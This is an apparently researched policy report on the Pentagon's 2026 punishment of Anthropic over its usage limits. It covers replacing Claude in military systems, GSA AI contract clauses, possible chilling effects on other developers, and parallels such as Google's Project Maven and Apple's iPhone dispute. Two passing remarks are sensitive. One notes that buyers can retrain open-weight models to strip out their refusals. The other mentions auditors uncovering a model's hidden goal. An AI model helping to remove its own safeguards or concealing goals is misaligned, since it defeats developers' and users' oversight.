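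Anthropic was the only major AI developer without a new Pentagon deal by the end of April, according to Axios. Each agreement made the next refusal riskier, because the Pentagon could replace a holdout more easily. Warren cited a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Hiring a company's competitors can therefore put pressure on it too, but this is ordinary commercial pressure, and the company can respond by making a better product.

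### Taking Claude out of military systems

Signing new suppliers did not by itself replace Claude. The military used it inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, so replacing it meant changing working software. A typical replacement has several steps:

1. The new model has to be running on a network cleared for the same level of secrecy.
2. The contractor connects it to the existing software and rewrites the instructions that worked for the old model.
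3. Testers compare its answers with the old model's on real tasks.
4. Users learn where the new model makes mistakes, and the contractor then removes the old one.

The Pentagon had to replace Claude during a war and under its own order to remove it within 180 days. US forces attacked Iran within hours of OpenAI's agreement, and they were still using Claude in operations there in mid-March.

Axios reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models in late April. By June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, and by early October it had finished. Much of the move therefore probably happened within a few weeks in spring, though the workflows that moved first may have been the easiest.

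The cost of replacing Claude is unclear. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each worth up to $200 million, but that covers only the AI services. The total would also include Palantir's engineering work, new security reviews and the time staff spent relearning their tools.

There is very little public evidence on whether the replacements work as well as Claude did. In its May announcement, the Pentagon said more than 1.3 million staff had used GenAI.mil in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts. But GenAI.mil is unclassified and launched without Claude, so these numbers don't show how well another model does Claude's former job in Maven. Warren objected that the department was presenting usage as proof of success, and asked what tests it ran to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models.

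Commanders had to remove Claude whether or not they liked the alternative, so meeting the deadline doesn't prove that the replacements were good either. The number of requests for exemptions would be more informative, since many requests to keep Claude would suggest that the replacements were worse. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a count.

The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is slight evidence that rivals could not match Anthropic at everything. But Mythos is said to be unusually good at cyber operations, so the agency's use of it is not much evidence of how the replacements perform in Maven.

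### Models that work without the developer's consent

Michael told CNBC in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He said the Pentagon had looked for several kinds of supplier, including makers of open-source models, which he called "a new effort here at the department".

He was probably referring mainly to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The Pentagon can copy such a model onto its own servers and run it indefinitely. The developer can't monitor, change or take back that copy. The license may still forbid some uses, but the developer would struggle to detect violations on a classified network.

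Claude Gov also ran on systems that Anthropic couldn't see or control. The main difference with an open-weight model is that the Pentagon's engineers can retrain it on military data and train away many of its refusals without the developer's help. The Pentagon also keeps its copy if the developer later objects to military work.

The Pentagon would still depend on someone to make the next model. A developer can stop publishing its weights, and the old version will gradually fall behind. The department also has to pay for computers and skilled engineers. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, and the Pentagon is unlikely to trust those with targeting.

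This may explain the Pentagon's interest in Reflection, an American startup backed by Nvidia. DW described Reflection as making powerful open-source AI, but the department approved it before outsiders could judge its product. The company had still not publicly released any model in July, when Warren wrote to Hegseth and asked how the Pentagon had chosen it.

Open-weight models also make a refusal less effective. A developer's limit can stop a government from using AI for a task only while no unrestricted model can do that task well enough. If an open-weight model can sort location records for a whole city, Anthropic's surveillance limit keeps Claude out of the work but doesn't stop the government from doing it with the other model.

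### From one contract to standard terms

Hegseth's January memorandum called for standard "any lawful use" language in all the Pentagon's AI contracts, but the department had not released that language when LexBlog described the plan. New purchasing criteria would also give the Pentagon the latest version of a model within 30 days of its public release.

The memorandum's deadline passed in early July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause. The May agreements suggest the department is applying the policy in individual contracts, but OpenAI's amendment suggests it will make exceptions. A published clause would show whether the "any lawful use" wording overrides a supplier's other terms or is only a starting point for negotiation.

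In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a similar rule for the contracts it manages for other agencies. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The clause would override any conflicting supplier policies.

Besides permission to use the model, the draft required that AI systems not "refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of their developer's "discretionary policies". A developer that blocked surveillance requests with a separate filter would have had to turn the filter off for government users.

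But under the next sentence, suppliers did not have to retrain a model or change its weights. It was unclear what would happen if a model refused because of its training, since the draft seemed to forbid the refusal while excusing the supplier from the main way of fixing it. In practice, the draft would probably have affected contract limits and external filters, and Anthropic's two limits would have been among the first removed.

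Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a much narrower draft in June. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained that under the new draft the government would get a license only for the purposes and work described in each contract. The license would also cover only the features the supplier sells commercially, so agencies would probably receive models with their usual filters.

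GSA announced the final version of the clause on September 28. It took effect on October 19, according to the blog Inside Government Contracts. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its usual purchasing regulations before it completes a formal rule. Officers could use the clause in new contracts immediately and could add it to existing ones. GSA still has to conduct a formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments.

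The final clause mainly protects government data. It applies when an agency buys a large language model or a product in which one plays an important part, but generally not when a contractor only uses AI internally. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explained that the clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service. A supplier therefore can't use its standard online terms to avoid the clause's data rules. Whether a particular usage limit conflicts with the clause will probably depend on what the agency orders. An agency that wants unrestricted use could still ask for it in an individual contract.

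Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes a provision that gives a supplier seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes its answers worse. Civilian agencies may thus see the loss of a safeguard as a problem, while at the Pentagon, Hegseth has treated some developers' safeguards as an obstacle.

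The clause also lets the government put some political pressure on suppliers. GSA removed most of the earlier references to "unbiased AI principles", which came from Trump's order against "woke AI". Suppliers now have to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in the same article, Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), that officials might still use the clause to try to "force the hand of a vendor", but had less opportunity to do so than under earlier drafts. An official who disliked a developer's politics could suspend its model under this provision without mentioning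 usage limits.

GSA's rules for open models may also affect which substitutes agencies can buy. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had worried that the June draft would exclude open-source AI, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The final version relaxes the rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights, but not for models that are only open-weight.

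That distinction makes sense as a precaution against hidden behavior. An agency can fully control an open-weight model without knowing what its developer trained it to do, because the weights alone don't show what data the model was trained on. Marks and colleagues' auditors found a model's secret goal when they had both its weights and its training data, and a fully open model gives an agency both.

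## Did the punishment make other developers less willing to set limits?

The punishment probably made other developers a little less willing to set limits, but the public evidence is thin and mixed. There is no well-documented case of an AI developer dropping a usage limit because of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted some version of the "all lawful uses" term in 2026, but OpenAI and Google had started loosening their military rules long before. OpenAI also won an extra limit from the Pentagon three days after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation.

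Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people or companies avoid doing something because they saw others penalized for it. Here, other developers might stop asking for limits, or they might keep asking but stop talking about them in public. The courts disagree about whether the government punished Anthropic for asking for limits or for talking about them publicly, so other developers can't be sure which could get them punished.

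### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a record showing that a developer dropped an existing limit after February 27, 2026 because of what happened to Anthropic, such as an email from a company lawyer. Weaker signs would include softer usage policies, executives who stop talking about military uses, investors who press a company to avoid a dispute, and companies that stop bidding for government work. If a second developer publicly refused a Pentagon term, that would be good evidence against a strong effect.

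Most of these signs are hard to interpret because Hegseth's memorandum of January 9 required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract seven weeks before he punished anyone. A developer that accepted the term in April may have done so only because it wanted the contract. To find a chilling effect, we would have to show that the developer gave up more than it would have given up just to win the contract.

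### Military limits were already loosening

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy. According to Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, the company wanted to be able to discuss cybersecurity tools that would protect critical infrastructure. In November 2024, Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military uses of its Llama models. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

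Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also let the company write separate terms for some government customers as early as June 2024. By December 2025, its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave the example of letting carefully selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations.

Three of Anthropic's four main American rivals relaxed a public rule on military use within about 13 months, apparently without any threat of punishment. The prospect of sales, such as the Pentagon contracts of July 2025, seems enough to explain these changes.

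Abiri argues that voluntary principles last only "until they become inconvenient". His example is OpenAI, which called advertising incompatible with trustworthy AI for two years and then, without being forced by any government, announced personalized ads in January 2026.

### Published terms before and after February 2026

| Developer | Before the punishment | After the punishment |
|---|---|---|
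| Anthropic | Public bans on weapons work and surveillance; looser terms for some governments since 2024 | Keeps the public bans and the two limits |
| OpenAI | Dropped its "military and warfare" ban in January 2024 | Accepted "all lawful purposes" on February 27; added a limit on purchased data on March 2; wrote national security principles into its general policy from November 20 |
| Google | Dropped its weapons and surveillance pledge in February 2025 | Accepted "any lawful government purpose" in late April, with soft wording on weapons and surveillance |
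| Meta | Exempted US national security work from its Llama ban in November 2024 | Not among the eight suppliers for classified networks in May |
| xAI | Signed a Pentagon contract in July 2025; accepted any lawful use by February 23, 2026 | Among the eight suppliers, as part of SpaceX |

xAI's decision can't be an effect of the punishment, because it agreed to the Pentagon's term before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. Google is a better candidate. It signed two months after the government punished Anthropic, and it settled for phrases such as "should not be used for". But it had abandoned its own pledge more than a year earlier, and Judge Lin had already blocked most of the punishment by the time it signed. A company with no fear of the government could easily have signed the same contract.

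OpenAI is the most informative case because more of its wording is public. Its changelog shows no changes to its usage policies between October 2025 and October 2026, a period that includes the months when fear of punishment might have led it to soften them. The tracking service ConductAtlas, in *Change record* (2026), detected an edit in June, but OpenAI had only added a language menu to the page.

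By July, OpenAI had written Principles for National Security Partnerships. The company said it would not support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment and accountability". It also ruled out letting a model automatically determine that a person meets the legal standard for arrest or surveillance. If a partner persistently ignored the principles, OpenAI might suspend or end the partnership.

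OpenAI then made these principles part of its general rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026) require customers to get OpenAI's approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, and even approved customers must follow the principles. OpenAI announced the policies on October 21, less than a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion. A company that thought any published limit was dangerous would probably have waited or kept quiet.

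However, these limits restrict the Pentagon much less than Anthropic's would have. OpenAI requires people to decide in advance what kind of target a weapon may engage, where, for how long and under what constraints, but not to approve each action it takes. For example, an officer could authorize a group of drones to attack any armored vehicle in one valley for six hours, and the drones could then choose which vehicles to attack. Anthropic's limit would presumably have kept Claude out of those drones. OpenAI's phrase "appropriate human judgment" is also very close to the wording of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

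The surveillance principle covers only "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis, so it leaves much the same gap as OpenAI's first contract clause and places weaker limits on purchased data than the March 2 amendment. OpenAI would still object if an agency inferred people's religion from phone records and used that information to disadvantage them.

A chilling effect might therefore show up in which limits developers choose. They may keep limits the government would accept and drop those it would fight. OpenAI's principles fit this pattern, including the statement that hard tradeoffs over force and privacy "belong to" democratically accountable governments. But OpenAI may simply believe this. We would need some sign that it had wanted a stricter rule and backed away before calling this a chilling effect.

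The punishment may even have helped OpenAI get its March 2 amendment. The Pentagon had just cut off the developer whose model it used most in classified systems, and it needed a replacement during a war, so OpenAI had more bargaining power than a week earlier. A rival can learn from Anthropic's case that refusing is dangerous and still find that, for the moment, the government needs to keep its remaining suppliers.

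Anthropic didn't soften its public rules either. It published a new policy on October 8 that took effect on November 12 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars ordinary customers from using Claude to build or run software for targeting or fire control, or to track people without consent, including by analyzing data that someone has already collected. Rijo noted that the company can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 version required it to learn of one.

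The same revision removed a ban on personalized political targeting, which has no obvious connection to the Pentagon. Developers revise these documents for many reasons, so counting the rules added and removed wouldn't be a good way to measure their fear of the government.

### What the industry told the courts

Four technology trade associations made the most detailed argument that the punishment would change companies' behavior. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which they filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, predicted that technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk.

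The argument that the punishment made other developers less willing to set limits depends on how the government usually buys technology. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, and sellers normally supply these on their standard terms. A company can sell the same software to a bank and to the Army under much the same license. If arguing over that license can lead to a supply chain risk designation, the company has a reason to give in early or not to bid.

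The associations also described what the designation cost companies that used Claude:

- Some contractors couldn't tell which parts of their software Claude had helped to write, so they didn't know what to remove.
- Replacing Claude would take some of them at least six months.
- The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to comply, but it expected some contractors to start within days or weeks.
- Cloud companies didn't know whether Hegseth's boycott stopped them from hosting Claude for customers with no military connection.

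These costs are real, but they fell on Anthropic's customers. TechNet and the other associations didn't name a company that had dropped a usage limit or left the government market. They predicted that companies would do so, and they had reason to make that sound alarming because they wanted the court to set the designation aside.

The costs to customers could still discourage limits indirectly. Suppose a defense contractor is choosing between two models of similar quality, one from a developer in a public disagreement with the Pentagon about surveillance and the other from a developer that has never objected to anything. After February 2026, the contractor has a good reason to choose the second, because it doesn't want to rebuild its product if the government bans the first. The developer that set the limit loses the sale, and may drop the limit to win the next one even if its executives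 don't fear Hegseth. This seems the most plausible way for the punishment to have affected other developers, since it works through ordinary purchasing decisions.

But contractors have had other reasons to be careful with AI models. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reports that large firms were demanding new guarantees or cutting back because they feared Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property. Palantir and Booz Allen are both big defense contractors, so someone who saw only that they were using Claude less might wrongly blame the Pentagon.

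In a brief to Judge Lin, 38 people who work at major AI companies said that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" and "professional debate" about the risks of AI. Their warning deserves some weight because they know the industry from the inside. But they were willing to criticize the government in court, and their brief can't show how many others decided to keep quiet.

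The government didn't contest this point before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so nobody tested the evidence, for example by asking whether a particular company had canceled a research paper or told its staff not to give interviews.

### Staff and investors

Employees of OpenAI and Google publicly supported Anthropic while their employers were competing for its military work. They filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit in March "in their personal capacities", according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The brief suggests that the punishment didn't silence everyone at rival companies. It is weaker evidence about the companies themselves, which negotiate the contracts and have more to lose.

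At a meeting in early March, Altman told OpenAI employees that they would not decide how the military used the company's models. They might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". A writer at the technology blog Techdirt, quoting from a partial transcript that CNBC had reviewed, saw the remark as a surrender of responsibility to Hegseth. Altman may have been making a narrower point, since Amodei had also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Altman had announced stricter contract terms the day before the meeting, so his position on individual operations didn't stop him from asking for a general limit.

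Anthropic told Judge Lin that some investors had contacted it with worries much like those of its customers. Others, including the Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Candide Group, supported Anthropic in court by joining a brief by the Freedom Economy Business Association. Their support is encouraging for a developer that wants to set limits, but many of these organizations invest partly for social reasons, so they may not be typical investors.

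Anthropic's record share sale in November is better evidence about ordinary investors. A board member at another large developer, though not at a small startup, could reasonably conclude from it that a company can refuse the Pentagon and survive.

Anthropic also drew support from people with no stake in AI, including 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists, who filed briefs in the case. Such support leaves a developer that refuses contract terms a little less isolated, but it doesn't replace a lost contract.

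### What Anthropic gave up before the punishment

Anthropic may have given up more usage limits in this period than any other developer. It agreed to drop all but two during the talks over GenAI.mil. Most of those talks took place before Hegseth threatened to designate the company. Ordinary bargaining seems to have removed more limits at Anthropic than the punishment is known to have removed at its rivals.

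Anthropic may have been sensible to drop restrictions it cared less about to protect the two it cared about most. Its decision shows that a developer can abandon a limit without being afraid, so a concession by OpenAI or Google isn't necessarily a sign of fear.

The two limits also seem to have had little practical effect until then. On February 27, Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, they had not affected "a single government mission". If that was right, a rival could accept "all lawful uses" without changing anything the military was doing at the time. An executive might see that as a small concession in return for a large contract.

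### Why the effect is hard to measure

Even if OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all loosened a military limit in the year after February 2026, that would be fairly weak evidence that the punishment influenced them. The government has punished one developer, and only a handful of others make comparable models. If each of the four had an even chance of loosening a limit without the punishment, and they decided independently, all four would do so about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But three of the four had relaxed a rule in 2024 and early 2025. If the chance for each was three in four, all four would loosen a limit about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Developers also copy one another, which makes a shared change even more likely without any punishment.

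The expected penalty also kept changing as the courts ruled. In the earlier example, a developer values a limit at $600 million and loses $100 million by refusing, plus $2 billion if the penalty survives in court. The probabilities below are invented, but they follow the direction of the rulings.

| Time in 2026 | Chance that the penalty survives | Expected cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
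| Early March, before any ruling | 60% | $1.3 billion | Gives in |
| Summer, after Judge Lin's injunction | 20% | $500 million | Refuses |
| October, after the D.C. Circuit's decision | 40% | $900 million | Gives in |

This developer changes its answer twice without changing its values. A researcher who compared only January with October would miss its different answer in the summer. If the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the case, the expected penalty could fall again. The model is also too simple, since OpenAI won its extra limit in early March, when the risk should have looked greatest. The Pentagon's need for a replacement and the public criticism of OpenAI's first contract probably mattered more than that risk.

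Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted by the government, that The Intercept obtained only by suing. They included a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

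Public policies don't reliably show what these contracts allow. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic still listed malicious cyber operations among the uses it would not allow governments. By January, its terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations. The two may be consistent, because Anthropic might not consider a lawful military operation malicious. But someone who had read only the public page would not have guessed that the Pentagon had this permission. A developer could similarly give up a limit in a contract without changing its public policy.

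Limits that nobody asks for are the hardest to detect. Suppose ten developers negotiate with the Pentagon each year. Before the punishment, four ask for a limit and two get one. Afterwards, only two ask, and both get what they want because they ask for something mild. Half of the developers that used to ask have stopped, but an outsider who reads the signed contracts will count two limits in each year and conclude that nothing has changed.

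It isn't clear how many developers wanted limits before the punishment. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors never raised its concerns, but four days later OpenAI wrote that several other frontier developers generally shared its red lines. Both statements could be true if those developers had red lines but hadn't mentioned them to the Pentagon. In that case, the punishment can't have caused their silence, because they were silent before it happened.

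### Data that would help

Dated contract drafts would be the most useful evidence. If developers asked for limits during the seven weeks between Hegseth's memorandum and the punishment, then stopped asking in March, the punishment would explain the change much better than the memorandum's policy would. A congressional committee or the Pentagon's inspector general could count these requests without publishing classified wording.

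Researchers could also compare what one developer asks of different governments. If a company kept asking the British and Japanese defense ministries for a limit on autonomous weapons but stopped asking the Pentagon, a general loss of interest in limits wouldn't explain the difference. The punishment might, but so might the January policy. The company's earlier Pentagon drafts would help researchers distinguish between those two explanations.

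An anonymous survey could reach companies that never asked for usage limits. It should go to the lawyers who negotiate government contracts, since executives may not know which clauses their company removed before sending a draft. The survey should ask whether the company considered a usage limit in the past year and decided not to propose it, then ask an open question about why. Asking directly about Anthropic would suggest an answer to respondents. The survey should also include small developers, because they are the least able to afford a long court case and the least likely to have a published policy that anyone is watching.

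## How have governments treated other companies that refused them?

By late 2026 the US government had punished only one AI developer in a dispute over contract terms, and one case can't show how governments usually behave. Companies in other industries have also refused governments. For each case, the useful facts are what the government wanted, which company refused, how the government responded, who replaced the company, and what the company and its peers did later.

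### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts review drone video, which was accumulating faster than they could watch it. The project's software identifies vehicles, buildings and other objects. Google supplied part of the software under a contract worth about $9 million.

Google's role became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying the company should not be "in the business of war", and some resigned. In June, the head of its cloud division told staff that Google would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. The company then published the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it dropped in 2025.

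After Google left, the Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir took over much of the work, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System, the software from which the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026. By May 2025 the department had raised the ceiling on the system's contract to $1.3 billion, more than 140 times the value of Google's deal.

Officials complained about Google, but no agency excluded it. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the country's top military officer, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, and Trump repeated the charge on Twitter. Eleven days later Trump met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and said Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military". In October 2018 Google had also dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit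 its principles. Four years later it won a share of JEDI's replacement, which was worth up to $9 billion.

The Pentagon treated Google much more gently in 2018 than it treated Anthropic in 2026. Trump was president both times, so a change of president can't explain the difference. The defense secretaries were different, but the companies' refusals also differed. Google wanted to leave and let its contract run out, while Anthropic wanted to stay and keep two limits on what the military did with its product. The Pentagon also depended very little on Google, because the project was only a year old and the software was still experimental.

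Google's rivals used the episode to reassure the Pentagon. In October 2018 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised the same month to keep supplying the military.

### Qwest's disputed claim

Joseph Nacchio ran Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver. He said that at a meeting on February 27, 2001, the National Security Agency asked Qwest for help that he considered illegal. He refused, and by his account the agency then kept Qwest out of Groundbreaker, a large project to modernize the agency's office computers and telephones. The court filings that describe the meeting are heavily redacted, so the public doesn't know exactly what the agency wanted.

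Nacchio had a strong reason to tell this story, because prosecutors had charged him with selling about $100 million of Qwest shares while he knew that the company would probably miss its sales targets. He said he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts. Prosecutors disputed his account, and the judge kept classified evidence for it out of the trial. In April 2007, a jury convicted him over $52 million of the sales. The verdict doesn't settle whether the agency retaliated, because the jury didn't have to decide that.

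Part of his claim is plausible, because *USA Today* reported in 2006 that Qwest had refused to hand over customers' call records after the September 11 attacks. But that request came after the agency gave Groundbreaker to a group led by Computer Sciences Corporation in July 2001, so it doesn't show why Qwest didn't get the project. The agency may simply have preferred the other group's bid.

If Nacchio was right, the agency could retaliate simply by choosing another company, without a designation, findings or an announcement. Amazon made a similar allegation after it lost the JEDI contract to Microsoft in 2019, blaming Trump's dislike of Bezos, who owns the *Washington Post*. The Pentagon's inspector general found no sign that senior defense officials had pressured the people who chose Microsoft, but he couldn't determine what part the White House had played because it restricted what witnesses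 could tell him. The Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021, before a court ruled on Amazon's claim.

Governments can also reward companies that cooperate. In 2008 Congress protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with surveillance after September 11. A company deciding whether to refuse has to consider such benefits as well as the possible penalty.

### Apple and the locked phone

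In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but it didn't know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the phone's software that would remove this protection and let a computer try every possible passcode.

Apple refused, and on February 16, 2016, the Justice Department got a court order requiring the company to write the software. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. Apple objected that Congress had never authorized such a demand and that the software would endanger every other iPhone if it leaked. It also argued that forcing its engineers to write code was compelled speech, a theory similar to the one Özden later proposed for Anthropic.

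No court ruled on that argument. The day before the hearing in March, the government said it might have another way to get into the phone, and a week later it had done so with an outside firm's help. James Comey, the FBI's director, implied that this had cost more than $1.3 million. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not pursued all its options before the government went to court.

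Trump, then a candidate, called for a boycott of Apple, but the Obama administration didn't stop agencies from buying its products. Google, Microsoft and Facebook supported Apple in court. Apple kept strengthening its encryption and had a similar argument with the Justice Department in 2020 over two phones used by a gunman in Florida. The FBI again got into the phones without Apple's help.

The order was an attempt to compel Apple, so it resembles the threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic more than the supply chain risk designation. The procedure was also much fairer. Apple could contest the order before it had to do anything, and it lost no customers to an official finding that its phones were dangerous. Anthropic had to go to court after agencies had already cut it off.

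### The executive orders against law firms

In the closest parallel to the Anthropic dispute, Trump signed executive orders in March and April 2025 against five large law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. According to Thompson's *US presidency* (2026), the orders revoked the firms' security clearances, restricted their staff's access to government buildings, and directed agencies to end contracts with the firms and their clients.

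Federal contractors also had to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. This would have worked much like Hegseth's secondary boycott. An aircraft maker that used one of the firms for a patent case would have had to tell the government, and might well have decided another firm was safer.

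The orders didn't ask the firms for anything, so none of them had refused a request as Anthropic did. But the first settlement showed what Trump would accept. On March 20, six days after the order against it, Paul Weiss agreed to do $40 million of free legal work for causes he supported and to drop its diversity policies, and Trump withdrew the order. Brad Karp, the firm's chairman, told staff that it could not have survived a long dispute because clients were preparing to leave.

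Eight other law firms made deals before Trump signed any order against them. Together the nine promised $940 million in free work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026). One of them, Willkie Farr & Gallagher, advised contractors on the Anthropic designation a year later.

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, the other four firms that Trump had targeted, sued, and all four won in trial courts between May 2 and June 27, 2025. In the first ruling, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Howell (2025) wrote that no president had issued such orders before. The four judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, each found a violation of the First Amendment.

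The government's motive was easier to prove in the law firms' cases than in Anthropic's. Judge John Bates wrote in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) that the executive order against the firm "makes no bones about why it chose its target". The government couldn't say it had dropped the firms for refusing an essential contract term, which was the explanation the D.C. Circuit accepted for Anthropic's exclusion.

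The order issued with Judge Bates's opinion also required the government to contact everyone it had asked about ties to Jenner & Block and permanently withdraw the request (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). This is a useful remedy for damage done through other companies, because a client that never hears about the ruling may go on avoiding the firm. The government also had to reverse any suspension of the firm's clearances.

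### The law firm appeals

The Justice Department appealed all four rulings to the D.C. Circuit, the court that later ruled against Anthropic. On March 2, 2026, the department told the court it was dropping the appeals, but it reversed that decision the next day. The court let the appeals continue.

Three judges heard the case on May 14. Abhishek Kambli, arguing for the government, focused on the security clearances and said that courts have no authority to review them. He also said that the firms had no constitutional right to hire lawyers whose behavior the president considered improper, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*. Two of the judges asked whether a president could then deny clearances to a group because he disliked it or because of its members' race. The third, Judge Rao, who was later in the majority against Anthropic,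 questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve the clearance dispute.

Observers expected a decision within weeks, but the court does not appear to have issued one by early December, so the trial court rulings still protect the four firms. The American Bar Association's separate challenge to the orders also continues. Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case* reported that in August the Justice Department was trying to remove Susman Godfrey as the association's lawyer because the firm's attorneys might have to be witnesses.

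The government's most likely way to save part of the orders is to win on clearances alone. That would resemble the present result for Anthropic, where a trial judge blocked the broadest measures and the one that survived most plausibly concerned national security. Losing a clearance can still be serious. Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, said lawyers elsewhere would conclude they could keep their clearance or sue the administration, "but I can't do both".

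### What other law firms did

The orders seem to have frightened firms that Trump never targeted. Reuters examined court dockets in the summer of 2025 and found that large firms were challenging government policies much less often. It also found that 46 of the 50 highest-earning firms had removed or edited website material about diversity. A year later, *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) reported that big firms were still mostly missing from lawsuits against the administration.

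This is better evidence of a chilling effect than exists for AI developers, mainly because lawsuits are public and military AI contracts are not. Some firms may instead have stayed away because their corporate clients preferred it, but it is hard to explain why firms made eight deals in advance unless they feared an order.

All nine settlements came after Perkins Coie persuaded Judge Howell to block part of the order against it on March 12, 2025. Karp's explanation shows why that early victory wasn't enough: a judge can stop the government from enforcing an order but can't make nervous clients stay. Lauren Stiller Rikleen, who runs a lawyers' group that supported the firms in court, told Thompson that time is "this administration's best friend" in lawsuits, because a slow appeal keeps the rest of the profession worried.

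It is also unclear whether fighting or settling worked out better for the law firms. At least 11 large companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, were reportedly moving work to the firms that fought. Masnick mentions a legal commentator's view that the firms that settled hadn't done badly, but he also reports that their deals had led to a new fight with Trump by July 2026.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

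In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two Israeli news organizations reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft bans the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 it said a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it had switched off some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defense ministry.

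In this case Microsoft acted first. It was enforcing existing rules, and the government hadn't demanded new terms. Microsoft could do this because the data was on its own computers. Anthropic, by contrast, could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or turn the model off.

Even so, Microsoft needed journalists to find the problem. In May 2025 it had reported finding no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. It said that in the later review it didn't read the ministry's files and relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy may therefore enforce a limit only after someone else exposes a violation.

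Israel does not appear to have imposed any formal penalty. Officials told reporters Microsoft's decision would not harm the military's capabilities, and the company continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. *The Guardian* reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the surveillance could continue with a different supplier, as Maven did after Google left.

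Israel had already guarded against this kind of refusal in Project Nimbus, its $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon. The contract, signed in 2021, apparently bars the companies from denying service to particular parts of the government. Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and lost, so it wasn't bound by that term. Such a clause has much the same effect as an "all lawful uses" term, but the companies accepted it before anyone depended on them, when they could still easily walk away.

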